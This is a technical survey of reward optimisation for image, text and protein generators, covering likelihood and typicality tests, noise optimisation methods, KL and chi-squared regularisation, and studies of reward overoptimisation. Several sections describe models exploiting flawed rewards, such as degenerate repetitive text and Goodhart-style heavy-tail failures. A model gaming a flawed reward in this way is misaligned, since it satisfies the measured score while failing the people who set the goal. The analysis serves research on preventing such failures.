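With larger models of faces, churches and ImageNet photographs, the dense images looked quite unlike ordinary samples. They were blank when the sampler stopped adding fresh noise at a high noise level, cartoon-like at a moderate level and blurred at a low level. None of the training sets contained cartoons. Latent diffusion models, the family that includes Stable Diffusion, behaved similarly.

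In another test, Karczewski and colleagues blurred face photographs at seven strengths, including no blur, with 192 images at each strength. Blurring always raised the likelihood, and stronger blur raised it more. Across all the images, likelihood had a 97% correlation with how little information the image contained, measured by its compressed file size. The heavily blurred images probably strengthen this correlation, so it may be weaker among ordinary photographs.

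#### How large is the incentive?

In an example from Ben-Hamu and colleagues, replacing a square in the middle of an ImageNet photograph with zeros lowered its score from 2.02 to 1.84 bits per dimension. The image contains 49,152 values, so the mask raised its log-likelihood by about 6,100 nats.

Suppose the same mask lowers the reward by 3 points. The combined objective still favours the masked image unless $\gamma$ is below about 0.0005. But at that weight, lowering the log-likelihood by 1,000 nats reduces the objective by only half a point. A weight small enough to avoid encouraging blank areas may therefore be too small to discourage much else.

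### Is the likelihood typical?

Another option is to treat a likelihood that is too high as equally suspicious as one that is too low. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, turn this into a test for a batch of $M$ images:

$$\left|\, -\frac1M \sum_{m=1}^M \log p(x_m) - H \,\right| \le \epsilon.$$

They estimate the entropy $H$ from the average log-likelihood of the training images. To set $\epsilon$, they draw many batches of held-out images and choose the value that 99% of the batches satisfy.

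They compared this with a test on the noise alone, which maps each image back to its noise vector and checks whether the norm is close to $\sqrt d$. The table gives the share of foreign batches that each test detected with Glow:

| Training images | Foreign images | Likelihood, $M=2$ | Likelihood, $M=10$ | Noise norm, $M=2$ | Noise norm, $M=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 42% | 100% | 9% | 19% |
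| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | 64% | 100% | 87% | 100% |
| ImageNet | House numbers | 78% | 100% | 0% | 2% |
| Clothing | Handwritten digits | 14% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Clothing | Letters | 8% | 69% | 96% | 100% |

The likelihood test was much better at detecting house numbers and digits, so the volume term can contain useful information. The noise test was better at detecting letters.

#### One image at a time

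Noise optimisation produces a single image, while the likelihood test worked best on batches of 10 or more. The test is weak on small batches because likelihood varies greatly among ordinary photographs, and plain ones score far higher than detailed ones. If CIFAR-10 log-likelihoods are roughly normally distributed, a 42% detection rate for pairs of images implies a standard deviation of over 1,000 nats. The log density of Gaussian noise with the same number of entries has a standard deviation of only 39 nats. An optimiser could therefore change an image's likelihood greatly before the test detected it.

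Larger batches do not always help. For a Glow model trained on celebrity faces, the likelihoods of CIFAR-10 images peaked at nearly the same value as those of faces, and were even closer to the expected value than those of test faces. A PixelCNN model trained on clothing had the same problem with letters, and the test detected only 1% of batches of 25 letters.

An optimiser could also pass the test by balancing two faults. If blanking out part of an image raises the log-likelihood by 6,000 nats, the optimiser can add artefacts elsewhere that lower it by the same amount. The total is then typical, although neither part of the image is. The vector of ones passes the norm test for a similar reason, since both tests reduce thousands of values to a single number.

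### Density depends on the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, raise a more basic objection, which applies even to a model with no errors. An image can be stored as pixel values, as a compressed latent or in many other ways. An invertible change $f$ from one representation to another preserves the probability of drawing a given set of images, but by the change-of-variables formula, it divides the density at each image by the factor by which $f$ stretches volume there. Le Lan and Dinh prove that a suitable $f$ can give the images almost any densities, including the same density for all of them. Every image then passes both a test that rejects low densities and one that rejects atypical densities.

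They illustrate the problem with 15,625 random pixels. Nearly all are shades of black, about one in 1,000 is white and about one in 10,000 is a particular dark grey. The white pixels stand out to the eye, but they have the same density as the black ones, because the blacks spread over a volume of colour space 1,000 times larger. Density tests therefore flag only the dark grey. *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations* (2022) describes the same failure in physics, where a change of variables can leave no low-density region to search for unusual events.

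#### What this means for optimisation

The densest point of a base distribution can depend on the coordinates used. Suppose a model generates a single positive number $x = e^z$ from standard Gaussian noise $z$. The density of $z$ is highest at $z = 0$, which gives $x = 1$, but the density of $x$ is highest at $x = e^{-1} \approx 0.37$. The model generates the same numbers whichever density one uses, but with a constant reward and a log-density bonus, an optimiser would return 1 if the bonus used the density of $z$ and 0.37 if it used the density of $x$.

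The choice of coordinates matters in practice for Stable Diffusion. The decoder turns 16,384 latent values into 786,432 pixel values, so its possible outputs have zero volume in pixel space and no ordinary density there. A likelihood bonus would therefore have to use the density of the latent, whose coordinates come from a separately trained compression network.

Fixing the distribution does not fully solve the problem. Le Lan and Dinh prove that an invertible change of coordinates can swap the densities of two chosen points while leaving a Gaussian distribution unchanged. In principle, this objection also applies to tests of typical noise. But a diffusion network is trained on noise in one particular set of coordinates, so those coordinates are a sensible choice for detecting inputs that training did not cover.

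Density ratios avoid the problem because, for two distributions $p$ and $q$ over the same images, a change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels in $p(x)/q(x)$. Le Lan and Dinh recommend comparing the model's density with that of an explicit background distribution, though this requires choosing the background. The KL divergence is an average log ratio, so it does not depend on the coordinates either.

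### Model error or thin regions?

Researchers disagree about why models assign such high likelihoods to foreign images. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, attribute them to error in the trained model. They reject the explanation based on typical sets, which assumes that house numbers are possible but extremely rare draws from the distribution behind CIFAR-10. They think it more plausible that such images would never be drawn from it, however many samples one took, and so have a true density of zero.

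They also prove that no test on a single image can beat random guessing against every possible foreign distribution. A likelihood test, for example, fails against any distribution of different images whose likelihoods have the expected spread. Similarly, noise vectors of ordinary length pass a test of the norm even if they all point in one direction.

Le Lan and Dinh are sceptical that the two sets of images are completely separate, since adding the slightest Gaussian noise to either makes every image possible. Their own objection also applies to a model with no error. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) notes that certain energy-based models, another type of generative model, give the foreign images lower likelihoods. But in its experiments, these models' densities are inaccurate away from the training data.

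#### High density, hardly any probability

*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024) explains how a model can give simple images a high likelihood without ever generating them. Simple images have a low intrinsic dimension, meaning they can vary in relatively few independent ways. They therefore occupy a very thin region, which can have a very high density but contain almost no probability.

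Suppose a model with 3,072 dimensions generates a flat, simple image with probability $10^{-100}$ and a photograph otherwise. Both kinds of image follow Gaussian distributions, but in 1,000 of the dimensions the standard deviation of the flat images is a tenth that of the photographs. This raises the density of the flat images by a factor of $10^{1000}$, while their rarity lowers it by a factor of $10^{100}$. A flat image therefore has a density $10^{900}$ times that of a photograph, although the model will never produce one in practice.

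The example suggests that the two explanations are compatible. Giving flat images any probability may be a mistake, but training on photographs would hardly correct it, because a probability of $10^{-100}$ barely affects the likelihood of the training set. Zhang and colleagues likewise find that a very small estimation error can cause these failures.

A log-likelihood bonus with weight $\alpha$ is about $2{,}072\,\alpha$ larger for a flat image than for a photograph. Under the KL-regularised objective, a distribution that generates only flat images instead incurs a penalty of about $230\,\alpha$, because the KL divergence depends on how rarely the base model generates them.

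The geometric explanation also leads to a detector that requires an image to have both a high likelihood and a high enough intrinsic dimension, and this detector clearly outperformed likelihood alone. However, the method for estimating intrinsic dimension from diffusion models gives very different values from older estimators, which is a weakness. The paper suggests that the detector still works because it probably needs only the ranking of images, not the exact values.

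Zhou and colleagues recommend sampling from a tilted distribution instead of optimising an image with a regulariser.

### The most probable text

Language models generate text as a series of tokens (words or parts of words), so each text has a probability rather than a density, and no volume term is involved. Le Lan and Dinh point out that the most probable outputs in discrete spaces can still be atypical.

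A simplified example is a language model that chooses each of 100 tokens independently. At every position, one common token has a probability of 50%, five others have 8% each, and 100 rare ones have 0.1% each. The most probable text repeats the common token 100 times. Its log probability is −69 nats, whereas texts sampled from the model average −205 with a standard deviation of 18. The most probable text is more than seven standard deviations above the average, and the model would produce it about once in $10^{30}$ attempts.

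Text has a version of the coordinate problem, because the probability of a text depends on what counts as a separate outcome. Le Lan and Dinh mention tokenisation and the choice of language as examples. Suppose one answer has 1,000 equally good wordings, each with a probability of 0.01%, and another has a single wording with a probability of 1%. The first answer is ten times as probable overall, but a search for the most probable text would return the second.

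#### Typical tokens

Locally typical sampling applies typicality to each token a language model generates. It compares each candidate token's negative log probability with the entropy of the distribution for that position, and selects tokens in order of how close the two values are until the selected tokens cover a chosen share of the probability.

In the simplified model, the entropy is 2.05 nats per token. The 8% tokens have negative log-probabilities closest to it, 0.48 nats away, followed by the common token at 1.35 and the rare ones at 4.86. The method excludes only the rare tokens if the chosen share is 90%, but at 40% it also excludes the common token, even though that is the most probable. The rule does not consider reward, so it does not set a limit on how far a reward optimiser may go.

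#### A log-probability bonus without entropy

Suppose that someone trains a language model $q$ to maximise a reward plus a bonus for text that is probable under the base model:

$$\max_q \; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[r(x) + \alpha \log p_{\text{base}}(x)\right].$$

This looks much like the KL-regularised objective, but it lacks an entropy term, as the following identity shows:

$$-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_{\text{base}}) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\log p_{\text{base}}(x)\right] + H(q).$$

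Without $H(q)$, nothing in the objective favours variety. The objective is an average of scores over texts, so the model can maximise it by always producing the highest-scoring text. If the reward is constant, the simplified model repeats its common token.

With $\alpha = 0.1$, the repetitive text has an advantage of about 13.5 points over an average random one, which a reward for quality would have to overcome. The bonus also favours short texts, because each additional ordinary token lowers the score by about 0.2 points. When the reward is constant, restoring the entropy term removes both incentives, and the best choice is to leave the base model unchanged.

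## Is it better to keep the whole distribution close?

The missing entropy term can also be restored when the outputs are noise vectors. Suppose that a method produces noise vectors with distribution $q$ instead of the standard Gaussian $p$. The KL divergence between the two is

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim q}\left[\tfrac12\|z\|^2\right] - H(q) + \tfrac d2\log(2\pi).$$

The first term alone is smallest when every vector is zero, which is the flaw in a log-density penalty. But concentrating the vectors also lowers the entropy $H(q)$, and the whole expression is smallest when $q$ is the Gaussian.

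### What the KL divergence charges for

If $q$ is a Gaussian with identity covariance and a mean at distance $a$ from zero, the divergence is $a^2/2$ nats, whatever the direction of the mean. A shift of 10 from zero gives a divergence of 50 nats, whether it is a smooth pattern or looks like noise. A fixed test on a single vector misses a shift that looks like noise. Across many vectors, the drift appears as a shared shift, which can be detected without knowing its direction beforehand.

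Selecting among ordinary outputs also increases the KL divergence from the base distribution. If a method only returns outputs from a region with base probability $f$, the divergence is at least $\log(1/f)$ nats, or 4.6 nats for a one-in-a-hundred region. This bound applies equally to pale ducks and to a particular style of painting, whereas a penalty on the noise is almost zero for either.

A limit of $K$ nats also restricts how often very improbable outputs can appear. If an event has base probability $\varepsilon$, its probability under $q$ is at most $(K + \log 2)/\log(1/\varepsilon)$. With $K = 5$, this bound is 11% for an event of probability $10^{-23}$ and 0.07% for one of probability $10^{-3560}$. Any single image can still be bad, because the limit applies to frequencies over many images.

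### Tilted noise gives tilted images

The ideal solution of the KL-regularised problem is a distribution over images, but a method can reach it by changing only the noise. Define the tilted noise distribution as $q^*(z) = \frac1Z\, p(z)\, e^{r(M(z))/\alpha}$. Shin and colleagues prove that the frozen model turns it into exactly the reward-tilted distribution $p^*$. For any bounded function $f$ of an image,

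$$\int f(M(z))\,q^*(z)\,dz = \frac1Z\int f(M(z))\,e^{r(M(z))/\alpha}\,p(z)\,dz.$$

When $z$ is Gaussian, $M(z)$ follows the base distribution, so the right-hand side is the average of $f(x)\,e^{r(x)/\alpha}/Z$ over images from the base distribution. This equals the average of $f$ under $p^*$. Two distributions that give every such $f$ the same average are identical. The proof doesn't require $M$ to be invertible, so it doesn't need the volume term, which takes a lot of compute. It also covers stochastic samplers if $z$ includes the noise from every step.

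Passing two distributions through the same function cannot increase the KL divergence between them, so a limit on the KL divergence between the noise distributions also applies to the resulting image distributions.

Shin and colleagues acknowledge that this target excludes anything the frozen model cannot already make, a restriction that every method with the same target shares.

### Sampling the noise with Langevin dynamics

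Min, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *ORIGEN*, sample from the tilted noise distribution in order to control which way objects face in a picture. One network finds each object and another estimates its orientation. The reward is higher the closer the estimated angles are to the requested ones. Each step adds fresh Gaussian noise $\epsilon_i$ to a gradient update, a procedure known as Langevin dynamics:

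$$z_{i+1} = \sqrt{1-\gamma}\; z_i + \frac{\gamma}{2\alpha}\,\nabla_z\, r(M(z_i)) + \sqrt{\gamma}\;\epsilon_i.$$

With a constant reward, the update keeps the noise standard Gaussian, because each entry's variance stays at $(1-\gamma) + \gamma = 1$. When the reward varies with $z$, the distribution of $z$ approaches $q^*$ after many small steps. For the linear reward in the earlier example, the chain settles around the ideal shift of 10 and stays random in all other directions.

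Min and colleagues compare their method, ORIGEN, with ReNO, which uses gradient ascent and a norm penalty. They report that ReNO gets stuck in local optima and controls orientation less well. Their toy experiment plots samples from the true tilted distribution next to those from ReNO and two versions of ORIGEN, one with a constant step size and one that adapts the step to the current reward. The adaptive version adds a correction term so that the chain still approaches the same distribution.

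ORIGEN returns the highest-scoring image in the chain rather than the last one, so its output is not quite a draw from the tilted distribution. If each of the $M$ steps followed the tilted distribution, picking the best image would add at most $\log M$ nats of divergence, or 3.9 nats for 50 steps.

#### Without gradients

Some rewards have no usable gradient, such as file size or the result of a protein-folding program. ZeNO, which Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) introduce in *Gradient-Free Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Generative Models*, replaces the gradient with trial and error. At each iteration it makes $N$ slightly perturbed copies of the current noise, $\sqrt{1-\beta}\,z + \sqrt\beta\,\epsilon_n$, generates and scores an image from each, and applies

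$$z \leftarrow \sqrt{1-\beta}\; z + \sqrt\beta\;\epsilon + \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{n=1}^N (r_n - \bar r)\,\epsilon_n,$$

where $r_n$ is the reward of copy $n$ and $\bar r$ is the average. The sum moves $z$ towards perturbations that scored above average. A final rescaling returns the norm to $\sqrt d$.

Kim, Kim and colleagues show that this approximates Langevin dynamics. In a two-dimensional test, they gave three clusters of points different rewards and counted how often each method ended in each cluster:

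| Method | Cluster 1 | Cluster 2 | Cluster 3 | KL divergence from target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilted distribution | 13.9% | 67.3% | 18.8% | – |
| ZeNO | 14.0% | 70.0% | 16.0% | 0.0026 |
| Gradient updates | 41.2% | 38.4% | 20.4% | 0.2481 |

ZeNO came close to the target, while gradient updates tended to move points to a nearby cluster. The test has no separate result for Langevin dynamics with exact gradients, so it does not show whether ZeNO's advantage comes from its added noise or from avoiding gradients.

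In high dimensions, the estimated gradient direction is inaccurate. For a linear reward and noise with as many dimensions as Stable Diffusion's, 16 perturbations give an estimate whose cosine similarity to the true gradient is only about 0.03, so most of each reward-driven update is random.

Short runs also stop well before the chain reaches its target. Shin and colleagues list ZeNO's default settings as $\beta = 0.01$, $\eta = 1.5$ and $N = 16$. Matching the update to the Langevin formula gives $\alpha = \sqrt\beta/(2\eta)$, about 0.033, so a reward gap of 0.1 would produce odds of 20 to 1 if the chain ran long enough to reach its target. But after 30 iterations, $z$ still contains $0.99^{15} = 86\%$ of its starting value. For a linear reward, the mean has moved only 14% of the way to its target, as if $\alpha$ were 0.24. The number of iterations therefore controls the distance from the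 base model as much as $\alpha$ does.

### Weighted particles

A more direct way to sample from the tilted distribution is to generate many images from the base model and pick one with probability proportional to $e^{r/\alpha}$. This needs roughly $e^{K}$ images when the tilted distribution is $K$ nats from the base, which is about 150 images at 5 nats and about $5 \times 10^{21}$ at 50 nats.

Particle methods spread the selection over the sampling steps. *Diffusion Tree Sampling* (2025) describes the usual scheme, which denoises a population of samples, called particles, in parallel. At every step, it weights each particle by an estimate of its future reward and resamples, so it copies promising particles and drops others.

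DAS, short for Diffusion Alignment as Sampling, which Kim, Kim and Park introduced in 2025, is a method of this kind. *Asymptotically Exact Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models via Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2026) sets out its intermediate targets:

$$\gamma_t(x_t) \propto p_t(x_t)\, e^{\lambda_t\, r(\hat x_0(x_t))}, \qquad 0 = \lambda_T \le \dots \le \lambda_0 = 1/\alpha.$$

Here $p_t$ is the base model's distribution at step $t$, and $\hat x_0(x_t)$ is the average clean image that could have led to the noisy image $x_t$. The coefficient $\lambda_t$ starts at zero, when the image is pure noise, and reaches its full value at the end of denoising. DAS also shifts each denoising step along the reward's gradient, then adjusts the sample weights to correct for the shift.

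The particles' weighted average converges to that of the tilted distribution as their number grows, but this guarantee doesn't cover a small number of particles. The early estimates are also poor, because $\hat x_0$ is an average of many possible images and, as Min and colleagues note, is often too blurry to predict the final reward. One-step models avoid this problem because every trial produces a finished image.

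Later work extends the approach. *Asymptotically Exact Negative Guidance* uses the DAS framework to steer away from unwanted samples, with the reward $\log(1-g)$, where $g$ is the estimated probability that a sample is unwanted. *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models via Trust-Region Iterative Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) treats image models and text diffusion models as the same sampling problem.

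### Learning the noise distribution

Langevin chains and particle methods start again for every image. Shin and colleagues instead train a second, smaller network to turn Gaussian noise into samples from an approximation of $q^*$. Their method, Noise Policy Optimization (NPO), draws noise from this network, passes it through the frozen generator and scores the resulting images. Training makes the network more likely to produce noise vectors whose images score above average. It uses only these scores, so it doesn't need the reward's gradient.

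The regulariser compares the new network with a reference flow that maps Gaussian noise to Gaussian noise. It approximates the KL divergence by the average squared difference between the two velocities, with every noise level weighted equally. Its coefficient is therefore not exactly $\alpha$, and the trained network only approximates the tilted distribution.

#### Results against fine-tuning

Flow-GRPO, the main comparison, uses reinforcement learning to fine-tune the generator itself. The results are averages over five runs on SANA-Sprint with four sampling steps. Diversity is the average perceptual difference between images for the same prompt, and the file-size reward is higher for smaller files.

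| Target | Method | Target reward | ImageReward (held out) | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic | Base model | 6.18 | 0.98 | 0.63 |
| Aesthetic | Flow-GRPO | 6.67 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Aesthetic | NPO | 6.54 | 1.03 | 0.66 |
| File size | Base model | −0.515 | 0.98 | 0.64 |
| File size | Flow-GRPO | −0.111 | −2.00 | 0.11 |
| File size | NPO | −0.185 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

For the aesthetic reward, NPO made about three quarters of Flow-GRPO's gain with no loss on either check. When the target was file size, Flow-GRPO's images became nearly identical. The diversity of NPO's images also halved, and their ImageReward fell by two thirds. Some loss is expected with this target, because plain pictures make smaller files and look alike. The KL penalty slows this change but does not necessarily prevent it.

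Shin and colleagues chose each method's settings by how high and how steadily the target reward rose, which could favour settings that over-optimise. But when they varied the strength of regularisation, NPO had the better trade-off on the aesthetic reward at every strength, so the choice of settings probably doesn't explain the gap.

The difference was larger for a four-step text model steered towards science. Flow-GRPO raised the topic reward from 0.13 to 0.59, but some of its texts consisted only of full stops. Perplexity, measured with a second language model, fell from 42 to 2.5 because the repetitive output was very predictable. NPO reached a reward of 0.94 with a perplexity of 47.5 and unchanged diversity.

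NPO preserved quality less well on protein structures. The reward rose from −0.86 to 0.81, while the share of structures that a real amino-acid sequence could plausibly form fell from 44% to 30%, with large differences between runs. The structures also became more alike. Flow-GRPO had a lower reward, 0.01, and none of its structures were plausible.

#### Results against search

After training, NPO costs 16 to 549 times less per sample than searching for good noise. The comparisons behind these figures vary in quality:

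- On SD-Turbo, NPO scored 6.46 for aesthetics in 0.15 seconds. Best-of-32 scored 6.57 in 2.5 seconds, and ZeNO scored 6.50 in 31 seconds.
- On the text task, best-of-64 scored 0.96 and NPO 0.94, at about a 84th of the cost. The figure of 549 comes from ZeNO, which scored only 0.54.

Best-of-N is a strong baseline here because it stays close to the base model. Its KL divergence from it is at most $\log N - (N-1)/N$, or about 2.5 nats for $N = 32$.

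#### A learned correction with a KL bound

LeNO, from Kim, Kim and Ye (2026), in *Learning Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Few-Step Generative Models*, corrects an ordinary noise vector instead of generating a new one. A network predicts a correction $\mu(z)$ for the current prompt, and the method adds it along with some random noise, then restores the original norm:

$$z' = \|z\|\,\frac{z + a}{\|z + a\|}, \qquad a = \eta\,\mu(z) + \sigma\epsilon.$$

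Kim, Kim and Ye prove that the distribution $q$ of the corrected noise satisfies

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) \le \frac{\eta^2}{2\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim p}\,\|\mu(z)\|^2.$$

When the correction is zero, adding random noise leaves the direction of $z$ uniformly distributed and the rescaling preserves its length, so the result is still exactly Gaussian. The next step of the proof is to compare the pair $(z, a)$ with and without the learned correction. The two versions of $a$ are Gaussians with the same variance and means that differ by $\eta\mu(z)$, which gives the right-hand side. Turning each pair into $z'$ cannot increase the divergence.

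This gives LeNO a penalty that is easy to compute and penalises corrections in any direction. However, the bound can be far above the true divergence. With $\sigma = 0.2$, a correction of length 1 that always points the same way has a bound of 12.5 nats, but in high dimensions the true divergence is only about 0.48 nats. Training also adds the bound to the objective as a soft penalty, so it does not enforce a fixed limit on the divergence.

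On the one-step model SDXL-Turbo, Kim, Kim and Ye compared LeNO with search that used 800 image generations per result:

| Method | Network evaluations | Aesthetic | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 1 | 5.34 | 21.93 | 0.76 |
| Best-of-800 | 800 | 5.71 | 22.99 | 1.20 |
| ZeNO | 800 | 5.75 | 23.04 | 1.26 |
| LeNO | 2 | 5.46 | 22.72 | 1.02 |
| LeNO with best-of-50 | 100 | 5.95 | 23.19 | 1.44 |

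A single correction achieved about a third of best-of-800's gain in aesthetic score and three quarters of its gain in PickScore. Choosing the best of 50 corrected images beat ZeNO on all three rewards with an eighth of the evaluations. After 800 training steps, two measures of diversity were between 99% and 106% of their original values. This is reassuring for small reward gains, but diversity might change more in a policy that pushed the reward as far as NPO did for file size.

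### Is a KL penalty more than early stopping?

A KL penalty says how far to go, but it may not improve the route. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, tested this with language models. A large reward network played the part of human judges, and its labels trained smaller reward networks for the optimiser to use. The researchers could therefore track the "true" reward, which first rose and then fell. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ and fitted constants $a$ and $b$, it followed

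$$R_{\text{best-of-}N} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b\log d).$$

The first curve peaks at $d = a/(2b)$ and the second at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. Because $a$ and $b$ depend on the quality of the reward network, the right KL budget does too.

When Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty during reinforcement learning, the true reward at a given divergence did not change. The penalty only made training settle sooner, much like early stopping. It also raised the measured reward at a given divergence, which widened the gap between measured and true reward. They caution that the result could be sensitive to their training settings.

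This agrees with image fine-tuning, where hacking was similar with and without a KL penalty, and with the linear example, where stopping at the right step was enough. A penalty still has practical advantages, because it can hold a long run at a chosen distance and no one has to find the right moment to stop.

Gao and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-N to achieve the same improvement. Some changes to a model raise the divergence without affecting the reward, and a small, targeted change can alter behaviour greatly. A limit on KL divergence that is safe for one method may be too strict or too loose for another.

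Later studies support the rise and fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward network, although a quadratic in $d$ fits about as well. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the original work found no clear relationship between the curve and the amount of preference data.

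#### How much variety does the entropy term protect?

The KL divergence increases surprisingly little when a model loses variety. If the tilted distribution has two equally likely kinds of image and the model produces only one, its divergence from the tilted distribution is $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats. With a hundred equally likely kinds, producing only one gives a divergence of 4.6 nats. Training can easily get stuck in such a solution, because the loss is small and the missing images no longer appear in the samples the model learns from.

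*Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (2025) attributes reward over-optimisation partly to this tendency. Its alternative method searches for varied, high-scoring samples, then trains the model on them.

### Rare errors with enormous rewards

A KL penalty can also fail because a rare event adds little to the penalty. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) consider heavy-tailed rewards, where the probability of a very high reward falls more slowly than any exponential. They prove that a distribution can then have an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small divergence from the base model.

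Suppose that an ordinary output's reward exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^2$. A model can raise its average reward by about 10 by producing such outputs with probability $10/t$. The table gives the divergence, and compares it with a light-tailed reward that exceeds $t$ with probability $e^{-t}$:

| Reward threshold $t$ | How often the model exceeds it | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
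| 10,000 | 0.1% | about 0.01 nats | about 10 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | about 0.00015 nats | about 10 nats |

With the heavy tail, the penalty approaches zero as the rewards become more extreme. If the extreme rewards are errors, the measured average rises without real improvement. The tilted distribution does not exist for the heavy tail, because its normalising constant, the average of $e^{r/\alpha}$, is infinite for every $\alpha$.

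Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit if true quality has no upper limit and the errors are light-tailed and independent of it. They accept that independence probably fails in practice.

Their tests on two language reward networks mostly suggested light tails. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores under one of the networks. Using the best sequence 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. The tests do not cover image rewards, but capping the score rules out the extreme case, because a reward with a fixed upper limit cannot have a heavy tail.

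The theorem shows that bad solutions exist, but not that training leads to them. Kwa and colleagues themselves think it more likely that both the reward and the divergence would grow during training.

### A penalty that grows with the density ratio

The KL divergence averages the logarithm of $q(x)/p_{\text{base}}(x)$, so making an output a million times more common adds only 13.8 nats for each time it appears. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue for adding the chi-squared divergence, which averages the ratio itself:

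$$\chi^2(q\,\|\,p_{\text{base}}) = \tfrac12\,(C - 1), \qquad C = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\!\left[\frac{q(x)}{p_{\text{base}}(x)}\right].$$

The reason is that $C$ measures how far a reward's accuracy on ordinary samples carries over to optimised ones. If $e(x)$ is the reward's error, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\,|e(x)| \le \sqrt{C\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{base}}}[e(x)^2]}.$$

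For best-of-16, $C$ is at most about 8.3, so the average error is at most 2.9 times the root-mean-square error on ordinary images. For a Gaussian whose mean has moved by 10, the KL divergence is 50 nats but $C$ is $e^{100}$, so the bound is too loose to show whether the reward is still accurate.

If rewards range from 0 to $R$ and the penalty has weight $\beta$, training with a KL penalty can multiply an output's probability by up to about $e^{R/\beta}$. Huang and colleagues show that the combined penalty lowers this limit to the order of $1 + R/\beta$. For $R/\beta = 10$, the limit drops from about 22,000 to the order of 11.

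The effect on shortcuts can be large. In the earlier example, 1% of ordinary images have a flaw that adds 3 points to the reward. With a weight of 0.5, a KL penalty lets the flawed share grow to 80%, whereas solving the combined objective gives about 5%. But the penalty applies to merits as well as flaws, so it also holds back rare images that deserve their high scores.

Huang and colleagues prove that, with their method, the number of human comparisons needed to match a given model depends on that model's own $C$, not on the worst $C$ among all candidates. The guarantee assumes bounded rewards and a model class that contains the ideal solution. It concerns language models trained on a fixed set of comparisons, so it doesn't apply directly to noise optimisation.

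### Penalising only doubtful samples

*GARDO* argues instead that KL penalties restrain the model too much, because penalising every sample slows learning even where the reward is right. It therefore penalises only samples that rank much higher under the target reward than under two other reward networks, about 10% of each batch.

The method also replaces the reference model with the current one from time to time, and gives extra credit to good images that differ from the others in their group. In these results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the target was GenEval, a test of counting, colours and positions. HPSv3, a preference score, played no part in training:

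| Method | GenEval (target) | HPSv3 (held out) | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| No KL penalty | 0.94 | 6.91 | 15.9 |
| KL penalty on all samples | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.7 |
| GARDO without the diversity credit | 0.95 | 8.61 | 20.0 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 25.0 |

The uniform penalty lowered the target score by 0.13 and gave the best held-out score. GARDO kept the full target score and recovered most of the loss on HPSv3, though its HPSv3 score stayed below the base model's. The paper's claim that penalising 10% of samples is enough to prevent reward hacking is therefore too strong for this task.

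Selective penalties can help a model learn to do things it rarely did before. After training with GARDO on pictures of one to nine objects, a model drew ten objects correctly 38% of the time, compared with 1% for the base model and 9% after training with a strong uniform penalty. Raising a success rate from 1% to 38% requires a divergence of only about 1.1 nats, so an ideal KL penalty would hardly prevent it. The slow progress under the uniform penalty more likely comes from how training computes the penalty, which is summed over every sampling step.

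Both of GARDO's safeguards have weaknesses. The check on doubtful samples misses any error that all three reward networks share. Replacing the reference model removes the fixed limit on drift. If ten successive references each allow $K$ nats and every shift goes in the same direction, the final model can be about $100K$ nats from the original, because the divergence grows with the square of the distance.

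### What closeness costs

Sampling from a tilted distribution gives a lower peak reward than optimising each image. This is partly intended, because the highest scores are often the least reliable. But someone who wants one outstanding picture and can inspect it may prefer an optimiser or best-of-N sampling.

Learned policies shift computation into training, which must be repeated for each new reward. Training LeNO's protein policy took about 36,000 reward evaluations, as many as ZeNO uses for 75 structures. LeNO's image settings imply at least 2.56 million generated images per reward (5,000 updates with 16 prompts and 32 trials each), enough to run an 800-image search for each of 3,200 pictures.

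With every method, the user must also choose the budget, whether as $\alpha$, a penalty weight or a number of steps. The right value depends on the scale and accuracy of the reward, so choosing it requires human ratings or a held-out reward whose errors differ from those of the target reward.
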